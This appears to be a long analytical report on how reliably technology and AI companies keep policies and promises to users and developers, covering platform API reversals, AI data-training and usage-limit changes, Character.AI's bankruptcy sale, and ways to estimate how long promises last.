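Reddit had offered a free API since 2008, and for years it relied on outside developers to make phone apps for the site. It had no official app until 2014, when it bought one of theirs, Alien Blue. Another popular app was Christian Selig's Apollo. In the interview *Apollo's Christian Selig explains his fight with Reddit*, Selig recalled a call on 26 January 2023 in which Reddit said it had "no plans to change the API, at least in 2023", and that any changes would be improvements.

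Reddit's "no plans" was a very weak assurance, and it lasted less than three months. In April the company announced that it would charge heavy users of the API. According to Fortune (2023), Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said it didn't need to give its data "to some of the largest companies in the world for free". He had AI developers in mind, since Google and OpenAI had both trained language models on Reddit posts.

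Selig learned at the end of May, about 30 days before charging began, that the price would be $0.24 per 1,000 requests for data. Apollo made about 7 billion requests a month, so its bill would have been $1.68m a month, or roughly $20m a year.

Huffman said the price came to less than $1 a month per user for a typical app. *Apollo Shutting Down June 30th* (2023) quotes a post in which Selig repeated Reddit's claim that Apollo's users averaged 345 calls a day, which would cost $2.48 a month each. Reddit thought this inefficient and pointed to apps that made 100 calls a day per user, which would cost $0.72. But Selig had sold annual subscriptions for $10, which brought in $0.58 a month after Apple's commission. Even at 100 calls a day, Apollo would have lost money on each of those subscribers until they renewed.

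In emails with Huffman and another Reddit representative (Selig and Huffman, 2023), Selig accepted that a free API was "not tenable" for a company about to go public. He offered to drop most of his free users, which would have cut Apollo's API calls by about 86%, and asked Reddit to halve the price and give him three months to adapt. Reddit refused to negotiate discounts but pointed out that the first bill would not be due until the end of August. Apollo closed on 30 June, and Selig expected to refund subscribers about $250,000, according to MacRumors' *Popular Reddit App Apollo Shutting Down After Today* (2023).

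Reddit seems to have had two aims, charging AI companies for data and ending its subsidy to competing apps, and to have used the first, more sympathetic aim to introduce both. Before it listed its shares in March 2024, it disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203m. But Apollo displayed posts to people and trained no models. Selig asked Huffman directly whether AI training was behind the price, and the published emails contain no answer. Huffman said more in an interview quoted by Gruber (2023), where he explained that the API "was never designed to support third-party apps" and that he hadn't realised how much they were profiting from it.

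Most developers kept free access. Fortune (2023) reported that Reddit put the figure at 98% of apps and exempted moderators' tools and some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities. Users were still angry, and moderators closed more than 8,500 forums in protest, but Reddit did not lower the price.

Huffman also said that Musk's changes at Twitter had reaffirmed his view that Reddit could be a good business. Because Reddit was watching Twitter, the two reversals are not independent evidence of how platforms behave. At the time, software developer Steve Troughton-Smith advised newcomers to be cautious about building on OpenAI's API, which could also disappear or become too expensive.

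### Netflix and Google Maps

Netflix closed its public API without a dispute over money. According to Lawler's *Netflix Will Shut Down Public API Support For Third-Party Developers*, the API dated from 2008 and let outside sites search the company's catalogue, which helped Netflix grow. In June 2011, Daniel Jacobson told developers in *Upcoming Changes to the Open API Program* that Netflix eventually planned to open the API to more countries. Less than two years later, Jacobson, who ran the API, announced that Netflix would immediately stop accepting new developers. Existing developers kept their access, but in June 2014 Netflix gave them five months' notice that the API would close.

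Jacobson said that Netflix's engineers needed to concentrate on its growing membership and the many devices that members used. This explanation is credible. API Evangelist (2013) argued that outside developers had built little of value on the API, and blamed them as much as Netflix. Netflix spared eight apps from the shutdown, including the search site InstantWatcher, according to Engadget's *Netflix is shutting down its API* (2014). The company no longer needed most of the developers it had invited, but it wasn't exploiting anyone who was locked in.

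Google, by contrast, kept its mapping API open but changed the price. From 2011, websites could load 25,000 maps a day for free, and Google planned to charge $4 for each extra thousand. Foursquare and others moved to OpenStreetMap, a free map made by volunteers, and in 2012 Google cut the charge to 50 cents. In May 2018 Google raised the charge to $7 and replaced the daily allowance with a credit of $200 a month, enough for about 28,500 map loads. For a site with 100,000 loads a month, spread evenly, the monthly bill rose from nothing to $500.

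Google estimated that most developers would stay within the credit. It postponed its requirement for billing accounts from 11 June to mid-July, and later gave some customers facing increases two months of extra credits. In March 2025 it replaced the $200 credit with separate free allowances for each service. In Google's example, a customer in India who had looked up 90,000 addresses a month for free would now get only 70,000. Each change looks modest beside Twitter's, but free use of Google Maps has now shrunk more than once, and the 2012 price cut is the only time that competition clearly pushed Google to change its terms in developers' favour.

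### Promises made to users

Facebook gave its users a formal say in its policies for nearly four years. After an outcry over new terms in February 2009, the company promised to put significant policy changes to a vote if more than 7,000 people commented on them. The result would bind Facebook only if 30% of active users took part.

| Vote | Votes cast | Needed to bind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
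| April 2009 | about 666,000 | about 60 million | 74% for Facebook's new terms |
| June 2012 | about 343,000 | about 270 million | 87% against its new data policy |
| December 2012 | about 669,000 | about 300 million | 88% against ending the votes |

Facebook went ahead with its proposed changes after each user vote. In the last vote, turnout would have had to be about 450 times higher to bind the company. Facebook said the system had come to reward the quantity of comments over their quality, which was fair, since people had organised campaigns to reach the 7,000 comments needed to trigger a vote. Facebook never broke its own rule, because turnout never reached the threshold that would have made a vote binding.

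When Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in February 2014, the messaging service's co-founder Jan Koum told users, "Here's what will change for you, our users: nothing." WhatsApp had also promised to carry no advertising. In August 2016, it announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other account data with Facebook, partly to improve Facebook's advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for advertising, but they could not opt out of the sharing itself.

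Facebook had also told the European Commission, which was reviewing the purchase in 2014, that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts. The Commission later found that the technical means existed at the time and that Facebook's staff knew it. In May 2017 it fined the company €110m for giving misleading information but let the purchase stand. The fine was less than 1% of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp. Facebook said the errors were unintentional. Brian Acton, WhatsApp's other founder, told Forbes in 2018 that he had been coached to tell regulators that combining the data would be difficult.

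Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, guaranteed that owners would not have to log in to Facebook every time they used a headset. In August 2020 Facebook announced that new users would need a Facebook account from October, while existing owners could go without one until January 2023. Luckey said that Facebook had approved his assurances and that he had believed them. If so, the promise was sincere, but he had left the company by the time it changed the policy. In 2022, after complaints from users and an investigation by Germany's competition authority, Facebook partly relented and introduced a separate account for headsets.

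### Policies that lasted

Other generous policies have survived for much longer, including some at companies with every opportunity to exploit their customers.

Wikipedia has let anyone copy and reuse its text since 2001. Volunteers own the copyright in what they write and license it to everyone, so the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, can't withdraw permission for existing articles. Volunteers can also copy the site and start a rival version, as many of the Spanish Wikipedia's contributors did in 2002, partly because they feared it would carry advertising. Wikimedia has since faced the same pressure from AI developers that Reddit complained of. It reported in 2025 that bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. It sells a faster, more reliable feed to heavy commercial users but still offers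 the free downloads. Reddit could have made a similar distinction between AI companies and client apps.

Amazon is a tougher test, since it is not known for treating sellers gently. In 2006 it launched S3, a service that stores files for other businesses. Software written for S3 in its early years still largely works, and the basic price of storage has fallen from 15 cents per gigabyte a month to 2.3 cents. In 2019 Amazon announced that it would stop supporting an old form of web address for stored files. Customers objected, and within days it agreed to keep the old form working for existing storage. These customers were locked in, because moving large amounts of data elsewhere is expensive. But Amazon still had a reason to keep them satisfied, since they paid every month and were deciding what else to buy from it. The payments company Stripe has a similar incentive. In 2017 Brandur Leach,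 one of its engineers, wrote that Stripe had kept every version of its API working since 2011.

GitHub has stored public software projects for free since 2008. Microsoft bought it in 2018, and the following January GitHub made private projects free as well, with limits that it later relaxed. A generous policy can therefore survive a change of owner. Free users help GitHub attract paying businesses, which want to use the site where programmers already work. They could also take their code elsewhere unusually easily, because the underlying software normally gives each of them a complete copy of a project and its history.

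### What the cases support

The table lists the main reversals. "Years" is the time from the start of the policy to the change, or to its announcement if the company announced it long in advance.

| Policy | Years | Notice | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: clients of any size | 6 | Six months; existing clients could double | Its own competing app |
| Twitter: promise not to shut down large clients | 10 | None | New owner |
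| Twitter: free API | 16 | One week, then short delays | New owner, debt and lost advertising |
| Facebook: friends' data for apps | 7 | One year for existing apps | Privacy; commercial motives disputed |
| Reddit: free API | 15 | Ten weeks, but 30 days from the price | AI companies' demand for data; planned share sale |
| Netflix: public API | 6 | None for new developers in 2013; five months for the rest | International growth; little outside use |
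| Google Maps: 25,000 free loads a day | 7 | About ten weeks | New pricing under Google's cloud business |
| Facebook: user votes | 4 | About three weeks | Low turnout |
| WhatsApp: "nothing" will change | 2.5 | 30 days to refuse advertising use | Integration with Facebook after its purchase |
| Oculus: no Facebook login | 6.5 | Two months for new users, over two years for existing owners | Integration with Facebook after its purchase |

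Half of these policies lasted seven years or more before the company withdrew them. An AI company keeping a policy for three or four years is therefore weak evidence that the policy will last. The list can't show how often companies reverse themselves, because these cases became well known through their reversals.

The cases support the idea that companies are most likely to withdraw a policy when they no longer need the people it benefits. Twitter and Reddit had their own apps by the time they made it harder for third-party apps to operate, and Netflix had tens of millions of members. Amazon and Stripe still needed the customers who relied on their APIs, because those customers paid them. Lock-in alone is a poor predictor of whether a company will withdraw a policy, since Amazon's customers were locked in too.

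These cases offer less support for Doctorow's idea of a deliberate plan. Twitter expanded free access two years before ending it, Luckey seems to have meant what he said, and Netflix had little to gain from trapping developers. The companies also did not follow his order, in which users suffer first and business customers later. In the API cases, outside developers suffered first, and users mostly noticed when their favourite apps stopped working. Facebook's whitelist fits his account better, because it suggests the company rewarded partners according to their commercial value.

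Companies often treated existing users and developers better than new ones. Twitter's clients in 2012, Netflix's developers and Oculus owners all got time to adjust that newcomers did not. The worst exceptions were Twitter in 2023 and Reddit a few months later, which gave developers with years of work behind them a month or less to prepare for a new price. Selig might have saved Apollo, his Reddit app, with a written agreement for six months' notice, which would have covered half of a yearly subscription.

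## What AI companies have done with theirs so far

The largest AI companies have all changed something that users or developers relied on, sometimes for the better.

### Training on users' data

Until August 2025, Anthropic trained its models on consumers' chats only if they opted in, apart from conversations flagged for safety review or submitted as feedback. When the policy ended, heise's *Opt-out required* noted that it had set Anthropic apart from its competitors. A pop-up then asked every existing user to decide whether to allow training, but the switch was already on, so anyone who pressed "Accept" without looking at it agreed. Wheeler describes the new system as opting out, while Anthropic calls it a choice because the pop-up asked users to decide.

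Anthropic softened the change in several ways. It extended the deadline for users to decide from 28 September to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Old chats stayed out of training unless the user resumed them, and users can keep a chat out of future training by deleting it. But even if users refuse, Anthropic reserves the right to use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train the models its safeguards team uses, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*

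Anthropic said it would keep consenting users' data for five years because models take a long time to build. According to heise, the company explained that a model released today began development 18 to 24 months ago. That justifies keeping data for longer than 30 days, but five years is long enough to develop two or three models in succession.

In July 2026, Anthropic told consumers that its products had evolved but its commitments had not. It listed three commitments: it doesn't sell their data, Claude has no advertising, and they can control whether their chats improve its models. The third is unchanged for anyone who joined after October 2025. But for someone who joined in 2024, Anthropic originally didn't use their chats to improve its models unless they volunteered them. The wording a user originally signed up to is therefore a better guide to whether commitments have changed than the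 company's own list.

Anthropic had moved to roughly where its competitors already were. By the end of 2025, the defaults were:

| Company | Consumers' chats | Developers and businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Used if the user allows it, with the switch initially on | Not used by default |
| OpenAI | Used unless the user switches training off | Not used unless the customer opts in |
| Google (Gemini) | Used, and reviewers may read some, unless the user stops saving activity | Used on the free API but not the paid one |
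| Meta | Used, with a right to object in Europe | Customers can run its open models without sending Meta any data |
| xAI | Used unless the user switches training off | Not used without permission |

OpenAI's rule against training on API customers' data without their agreement is one of the oldest user-friendly policies in the industry. Before March 2023, OpenAI could train on data sent through its API unless the customer objected. It then reversed the default and said it would normally delete the data after 30 days. It has since obtained some of the data without breaking the rule, by offering free usage to developers who agree to share theirs. The training rule was still in its developer documentation in late 2025, and OpenAI has good commercial reasons to keep it, since few businesses would send confidential documents to a supplier that might train on them.

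The promise to delete data proved less secure. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats and API data that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI fought the order, which applied until late September. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers. It also did not affect developers whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored none of their data, because there was nothing to preserve.

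Other companies have widened their use of consumer data. In September 2025, Google began using a sample of the files people upload to Gemini to improve its services, unless they had turned off the relevant setting. In December, Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements people see. Users couldn't opt out, but the change didn't apply in the European Union, the UK or South Korea.

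In July 2024, users of X (formerly Twitter) discovered that a setting letting xAI train Grok on their posts was on by default. Ireland's data protection regulator took X to court, and within weeks the company agreed to stop using posts it had collected from Europeans over the previous three months. Users elsewhere had to find the setting and turn it off themselves.

### Prices and usage limits

Prices for developers have mostly fallen. AI companies charge them by the token, a unit of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens of input for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $1.25 for the much more capable GPT-5 in August 2025, a drop of 96%. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025. But some prices have risen. Google doubled the input price of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 15 to 30 cents per million tokens when the model left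 preview in June 2025.

Subscriptions are harder to judge by price. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month when it launched in February 2023 and still did three years later. But a company that charges a flat fee loses money on its heaviest users, and they now use much more because they run programs that write code for hours at a time. Companies have responded mainly by changing usage limits.

Cursor, a code editor that runs other companies' models, handled a change to its $20 plan badly. In June 2025 it replaced the plan's 500 fast requests a month with $20 worth of usage at the model developers' prices. Some subscribers used this up in days and then had to pay extra. Cursor apologised within three weeks, refunded unexpected charges, and let existing subscribers keep the old limit if they asked. It had little room to be generous, since it had to pay companies such as Anthropic for every request.

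In August 2025, Anthropic introduced weekly limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, which it said would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It began loosening them on 13 May 2026 with a temporary 50% increase. In *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), Anthropic told subscribers that their limits would return to standard levels when the offer ended, but it kept postponing the end date. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, counted four extensions and described planning long coding jobs around the larger allowance.

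On 29 August, Anthropic announced that it would permanently raise the standard limits by 25% from 14 September. It acknowledged in the same announcement (reproduced in Reece, 2026) that this was a 17% cut from subscribers' current limits, which the promotion had set 50% above the standard. Reece called this "actually bad news", and Le Monde Informatique also put the cut in its headline, *Claude Code : ses limites hebdomadaires actuelles réduites de 17 %*.

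Anthropic did not break a promise, because it had said the limits would fall back to 100 and it left them at 125. Vonk also reported that the company had warned in August that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks. But after four months and several extensions, subscribers had reasonably started to treat 150 as normal. The standard allowance is a better guide to whether a plan is worth its price than a promotional one, however often the company extends the promotion.

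A smaller allowance can still cover more work if the models become more efficient. According to Anthropic's filing, customers' cost per task fell 40% between two versions of Opus. If each task also used 40% less of a subscriber's allowance, the September limit would cover about 39% more tasks than the August limit did with the older model (0.83 ÷ 0.6 = 1.39). Subscribers can't easily check this, because they see a percentage of their limit rather than the cost of each task. They may also give a better model harder work.

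### Developers' access

In March 2023, OpenAI told users of its Codex models, which wrote computer code, that it would withdraw them in three days. This may be the shortest notice any large AI company has given developers. The models were a free trial product, so OpenAI had no paying customers to consider, and it could point users to better models. But researchers had used Codex in about a hundred papers, and they couldn't repeat those experiments without the models. After they protested, OpenAI kept the models available to researchers who applied for access.

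OpenAI has since given developers much longer to adapt. In July 2023 it gave six months' notice that it would retire its older GPT-3 models, and it offered to pay some customers' costs of converting their data. In August 2025 it gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, a set of tools for building chatbots. Anthropic promises developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. These policies apply when a company retires a product for everyone, and they are little help to an individual developer whose supplier wants to cut it off.

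In June 2025, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given his company less than five days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude. Users could still connect Windsurf to Claude if they paid Anthropic for their own API access. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, which was planning to buy Windsurf. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored its access. The quick restoration suggests that OpenAI's planned purchase mattered more than the shortage of capacity.

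In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for safety tests and comparisons. OpenAI has a similar rule against using its models' output to develop competing models. Developers can read these restrictions before signing up, but it is harder to predict when a supplier will start to regard a customer as a competitor, as Windsurf found.

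A flat-rate Claude subscription can buy far more usage than the same money would on the API, so some developers made tools that logged in to customers' subscriptions by posing as Claude Code. On 9 January 2026 Anthropic started blocking these tools, according to 2026-aihackers.pages.dev, an anonymous site for developers. Anthropic had never offered subscriptions for use in other companies' tools, so it broke no commitment, but it had tolerated the practice long enough for people to depend on it. OpenAI responded by letting its subscribers use some of the same tools. That may be a lasting difference between the two companies, or OpenAI may be at an earlier stage of the same policy.

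Companies have sometimes withdrawn access for reasons that many users would accept. In January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, xAI limited its image generation on X to paying subscribers. Critics objected that this turned abuse into a paid feature, and X then said it had blocked such edits for everyone. In 2025, Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the company called this an extraordinary step. Parents had already sued over the deaths of teenagers who used the service.

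### Retired models

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users disliked the new model's manner, and some had become attached to the old one. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Altman promised plenty of notice before removing it again.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though given ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people. Altman had promised plenty of notice without saying how much, so OpenAI could later choose a period that suited it. Few people would call fifteen days plenty, and OpenAI had given developers three months when it withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in 2025. Business customers who had built their own versions of ChatGPT on GPT-4o kept it until April.

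In November 2025, Anthropic made a more specific commitment to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. This means Anthropic could bring back an old model, but it doesn't entitle anyone to use one. So far the company has done more than it promised. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying subscribers and to developers who request it. Storing a model costs far less than running it for customers, so the promise to store models is much more likely to last than customers' access to them.

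### Meta's terms for businesses

In October 2026, Meta proposed new terms for businesses with accounts on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. The terms would have let Meta crawl any website associated with an account and use the content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train" its products (quoted in Cole, 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause*). Businesses would have received no payment and could have refused only by giving up their accounts. The change was due to take effect on 30 October, about two weeks after Nieman Lab first reported it.

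News publishers had the most to lose because they depend on Meta's platforms to reach readers and feared that Meta would use their articles to build competing AI products. Meta said it wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites, to improve its advertisements and recommendations. According to *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026), it also said the terms would not change how it used web crawlers. The Association of American Publishers replied that by asking for permission, Meta was implicitly admitting that it needed permission.

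Meta gave way in stages, which Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, set out by date:

- On 16 October, the day after the first report, it deleted the word "train" and limited the use of content to advertising and business products. Legal experts told Nieman Lab that the permission was still broad.
- On 23 October it postponed the change to 20 November.
- On 28 October it promised to consult publishers first. The same day, a Norwegian court suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies, and a Brazilian court also blocked them.
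- On 30 October, the UK's competition regulator opened an investigation.
- In the first week of November, Meta paused the change indefinitely and said its existing terms remained in effect.

Publishers won because they could act together. The association behind the Norwegian case represents newspapers with about 97% of the country's circulation. Ordinary users have had less success. Ortutay and Ciobanu pointed out that Meta could already train its models on users' public posts.

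The pause has given publishers time and a promise of consultation, but Meta has not agreed to stay off their websites. If Meta is right that the new terms would not have changed how it crawls websites, withdrawing them doesn't change that either. Meta has also resumed a paused plan before. In June 2024 it suspended its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts at the request of Ireland's regulator, and in May 2025 it went ahead, with a form for people who wanted to object.

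### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its business up for sale. Users had told its characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. According to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026), a chatbot posing as a therapist told consumer groups that tested it, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A user might well have believed this, though few courts would treat it as the company's considered policy.

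Character.AI told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", as quoted in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). But its written policy also reserved the right to disclose information in a merger or a sale of company assets, according to ConductAtlas. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued this clause already allowed the transfer. The two statements are compatible if "sell" means selling data by itself, but a user who read only the first would have had no reason to expect an auction.

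The opening bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it. It offered to pay $10m in cash and take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential. The proposed agreement neither required the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections nor limited what it could do with the data.

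The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected and wanted the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive conversations from any sale, and to impose conditions on any buyer. By then, the case had a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on the sale of personal data. The judge had encouraged Character.AI to consider an ombudsman but had not required it to have one.

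On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32m. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), user data will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts and associated data will not. The company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer and said the new owner would maintain its privacy standards. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

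Keeping the data with the service benefits users, many of whom would be upset to lose years of conversations, but they would probably also want a say in who gets them. Excluding minors, which followed the states' objection, is a substantial concession, but the protection may have gaps. A teenager who gave a false age may be registered as an adult. Someone who wrote to a character at 16 and is now 18 may no longer count as a minor, although the states had objected to the sale of chats that users wrote as minors.

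The buyer is also getting Character.AI's models, which the company has disclosed it trains on users' conversations. Jones argues that removing children's chats from the sale would not remove what the models had learned from those chats. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built the models.

A company's reputation does little to protect its users in a bankruptcy. Character.AI is selling its business to pay its creditors, so it has no future sales that a bad reputation could hurt, and Smirks and Pangs has no reputation to lose. Users of any small AI company should read the clause on mergers and asset sales as carefully as the one on training.

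### The record so far

Business customers have usually done better than consumers. They were exempt when Anthropic changed its rules on training, and they kept GPT-4o for longer. Consumers got some protection when regulators intervened or many users complained at once. Windsurf, which fared badly because a competitor was about to buy it, is the clearest exception among paying businesses. In the table, "weakened" means that part of the original benefit survived.

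| Policy or practice | Outcome | Who was protected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no training on API data by default | Kept since 2023 | Developers and businesses |
| OpenAI: deletion after 30 days | Interrupted by a court order in 2025 | Enterprise customers and developers with no-storage agreements |
| Anthropic: no training on consumers' chats unless they opt in | Reversed in 2025 | Business and API customers; consumers who refused |
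| Google: Gemini uploads not used to improve its services | Weakened in 2025 | Users who turned the setting off |
| X and xAI: posts not used to train Grok | Reversed by 2024 | Europeans, after the regulator sued |
| Anthropic: no weekly limit on Claude Code | Reversed in 2025; limits loosened in 2026 | Lighter users |
| Anthropic: temporary 50% increase in Claude Code's weekly limits | Kept, and extended | All eligible subscribers, who permanently kept half the increase |
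| Cursor: 500 fast requests a month | Weakened in 2025 | Existing subscribers who asked to keep them |
| OpenAI: free access to Codex models | Reversed in 2023 with three days' notice | Researchers, after protests |
| Anthropic: Windsurf's direct access to Claude | Withdrawn in June 2025, restored in July | Windsurf users who paid for their own API access |
| Anthropic: subscriptions tolerated in outside tools | Ended in 2026 | Users of Claude Code and the API |
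| OpenAI: "plenty of notice" for GPT-4o | Weakened: 15 days | Some business customers, until April |
| Anthropic: preserving retired models | Kept since 2025 | Paying users of Opus 3 |
| Meta: business terms without the new crawling permission | Kept for now, with the change paused | Publishers and other business account holders |
| Character.AI: no sale of personal information | Weakened, if the court approves the sale | Users registered as under 18 |

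## Turning the record into a rate

Of the fifteen AI policies just listed, five ended outright and another six survived but were weakened or interrupted. The failure rate is one in three if only outright endings count, or nearly three in four if every setback counts. Users need to know how long a promise is likely to last, which neither rate measures.

### The calculation

We can estimate the yearly rate of reversal by dividing the number of reversals in a record by the total time its promises lasted, or have lasted so far. A promise that a company kept for six years adds six promise-years to the total, whether or not the company then broke it. Four reversals in 40 promise-years is a rate of 0.1 a year.

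If the risk is the same every year, the chance that a promise lasts t years is

e^(−ht),

where h is the yearly rate and e is about 2.718. At a rate of 0.1, the chance of lasting five years is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. It isn't 50%, as five deductions of 10% would suggest, because each year's risk applies only to promises that have survived until then. The chance of lasting one year is about 90%. The same promise may therefore be good enough for someone buying an annual subscription and too risky for someone building a business.

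Counting years keeps recent promises from looking safer than they are. A company that made ten promises a year ago and has kept nine has a 90% record, but at that pace only about 59% would survive five years. Even if the company had kept all ten, the true rate of breaking promises could still be as high as 0.3 per promise per year, because that rate would produce a clean first year about one time in 20. At that rate, a promise has only a 22% chance of lasting five years.

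Four reversals in 40 promise-years are also too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval for the yearly reversal rate is about 0.03 to 0.26, which corresponds to a 28% to 87% chance that a promise lasts five years.

### What spoils the estimate

Journalists report reversals, but few report that a company has gone another year without showing advertisements, so the record may leave out promises that companies kept. If the 40 promise-years omitted another 20 of kept promises, the rate would fall from 0.1 to 4/60, or 0.067 a year, and the chance of a promise lasting five years would rise from 61% to 72%.

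The ten reversals at Twitter, Facebook and the other older platforms came after a total of 80 promise-years. That is a rate of 0.125 a year, which gives a promise a 54% chance of lasting five years. But those policies are on the list because they ended. Wikipedia's free licence, Amazon's S3, GitHub's free public projects and the first six years of Stripe's API add 69 years without a reversal. Including them lowers the rate to 0.067 a year and raises the five-year chance to 71%. The larger sample isn't fair either, because those four are well known for having lasted.

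The reversals are not independent. Facebook accounts for four of the ten and Twitter for three, and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter ended two policies within weeks. If a new owner breaks four promises in a week, the rate is still four reversals in 40 promise-years, but it is much less certain because it depends on one person's decision.

The risk may also rise once a company stops growing quickly, in which case its early record would understate the later risk. Suppose the rate is 0.05 a year for the first five years and 0.2 a year after that. A promise then has a 29% chance of lasting ten years, but an estimate based only on the first five years would be 61%. Similarly, years in which a company had nothing to gain by breaking a promise are weak evidence, as when it promised not to sell data but nobody had offered to buy it.

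Finally, anyone counting promises has to define "kept" before looking at the cases, or they will be tempted to adjust the definition to suit companies they like or dislike. The definition should specify the wording of the promise, the date it began, the smallest change that counts as a reversal, and how to count a promise that simply disappears.

### Corporate emissions targets

The best large study of corporate pledges, *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), followed 1,041 firms that had set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It found that 633 firms met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320 (31%) had stopped mentioning them by the time the results were due. The airline Finnair, for example, left its 2020 target out of that year's financial statements and set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according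 to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

The share of targets that firms kept depends heavily on how one treats those 320:

| Treatment of the targets that disappeared | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 88% |
| Count them all as missed | 61% |
| Estimate the results from the firms' emissions | About 72% |

The last figure is rough. Jiang and colleagues could calculate results for targets that promised a fixed cut in total emissions, and found that firms would have missed 63% of the ones that disappeared. The 72% is based on the assumption that the same was true of the other disappeared targets.

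News coverage of these targets was biased in companies' favour. Jiang and colleagues found articles about 48 of the successes, three of the failures and none of the disappearances. Someone relying on the press would have put the failure rate at 6%. Twelve firms issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets. Only a third of the available sustainability reports from firms that failed disclosed the failure. Reversals make news when people can see them, as they can with advertisements in a chatbot.

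Missing a target had no measurable effect on a firm's share price, its environmental ratings or the tone of its media coverage, although announcing the target had improved the ratings and the coverage. Since most firms met their targets anyway, fear of punishment is unlikely to be the main reason companies keep such promises. Some may have promised only what they already expected to do, although the researchers found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the firm missed it.

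*Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), a later working paper by the same researchers, suggests that share prices can help identify serious promises. It covered 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall afterwards. The firms whose shares fell furthest went on to cut their emissions more, perhaps because investors recognised which promises would cost money. This evidence is tentative because the earlier study found no significant market reaction to announcements, but a promise is probably more than publicity if it worries the company's shareholders.

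### Scores for AI companies

In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI systems. Two of them independently scored each company on every question, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what it promised.

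The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this category, 17% and 22.9%, but only the first is consistent with the scores it reports for individual companies.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protected its weights perfectly but published nothing about it would get zero. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Other features of the method made scores too high. Companies that produced no audio or images automatically passed the questions on labelling AI-generated media, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for steps towards a commitment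 even when a company's other conduct worked against it.

The 53% figure is therefore not the chance that an AI company keeps its word. The study also doesn't measure time, so it can't provide a yearly rate. It is better evidence that vague promises are hard to check. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, partly because it was unclear what a promise to "empower" safety teams or "advance" privacy required.

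The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more recent conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

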